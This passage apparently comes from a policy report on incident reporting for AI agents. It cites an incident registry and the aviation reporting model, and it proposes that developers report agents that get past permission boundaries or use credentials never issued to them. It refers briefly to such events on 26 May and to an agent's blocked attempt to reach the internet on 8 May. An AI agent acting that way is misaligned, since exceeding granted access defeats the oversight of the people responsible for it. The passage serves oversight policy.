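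Public records give a rough idea of what a reporting threshold based on harm would leave out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving agents that became public between 2022 and 2026. In 336 of these, an agent built on generative AI took action, and 81 of the 336 (24%) caused actual harm. Kumar and colleagues caution that this percentage describes their collection and not the risk of using agents, since many of the harmless cases are demonstrations by researchers. Regulators would lose little information by excluding demonstrations, which researchers publish anyway, but more by excluding harmless incidents from real use or internal tests, which companies have fewer reasons to reveal.

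Somebody has to analyse incident reports, because collecting information does not reduce risk by itself, as Sidhu and colleagues note. They add that methods for finding the causes of AI incidents are still immature. Researchers have tried using language models to suggest causes from incident reports, which could help a small office handle many reports. METR's experience suggests that people would still have to check the important reports.

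Companies may also respond to a broad duty by reporting as little as they can. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes names from reports and generally does not punish people for making them. NIS2 already follows part of this model by letting organisations report near misses voluntarily. A similar rule for agents could require developers to report any agent that got past a permission boundary or used a credential nobody had issued to it, even if it hurt no one, and let them report blocked attempts voluntarily. Under that rule, the developer would have had to report the events of 26 May but not the failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May.
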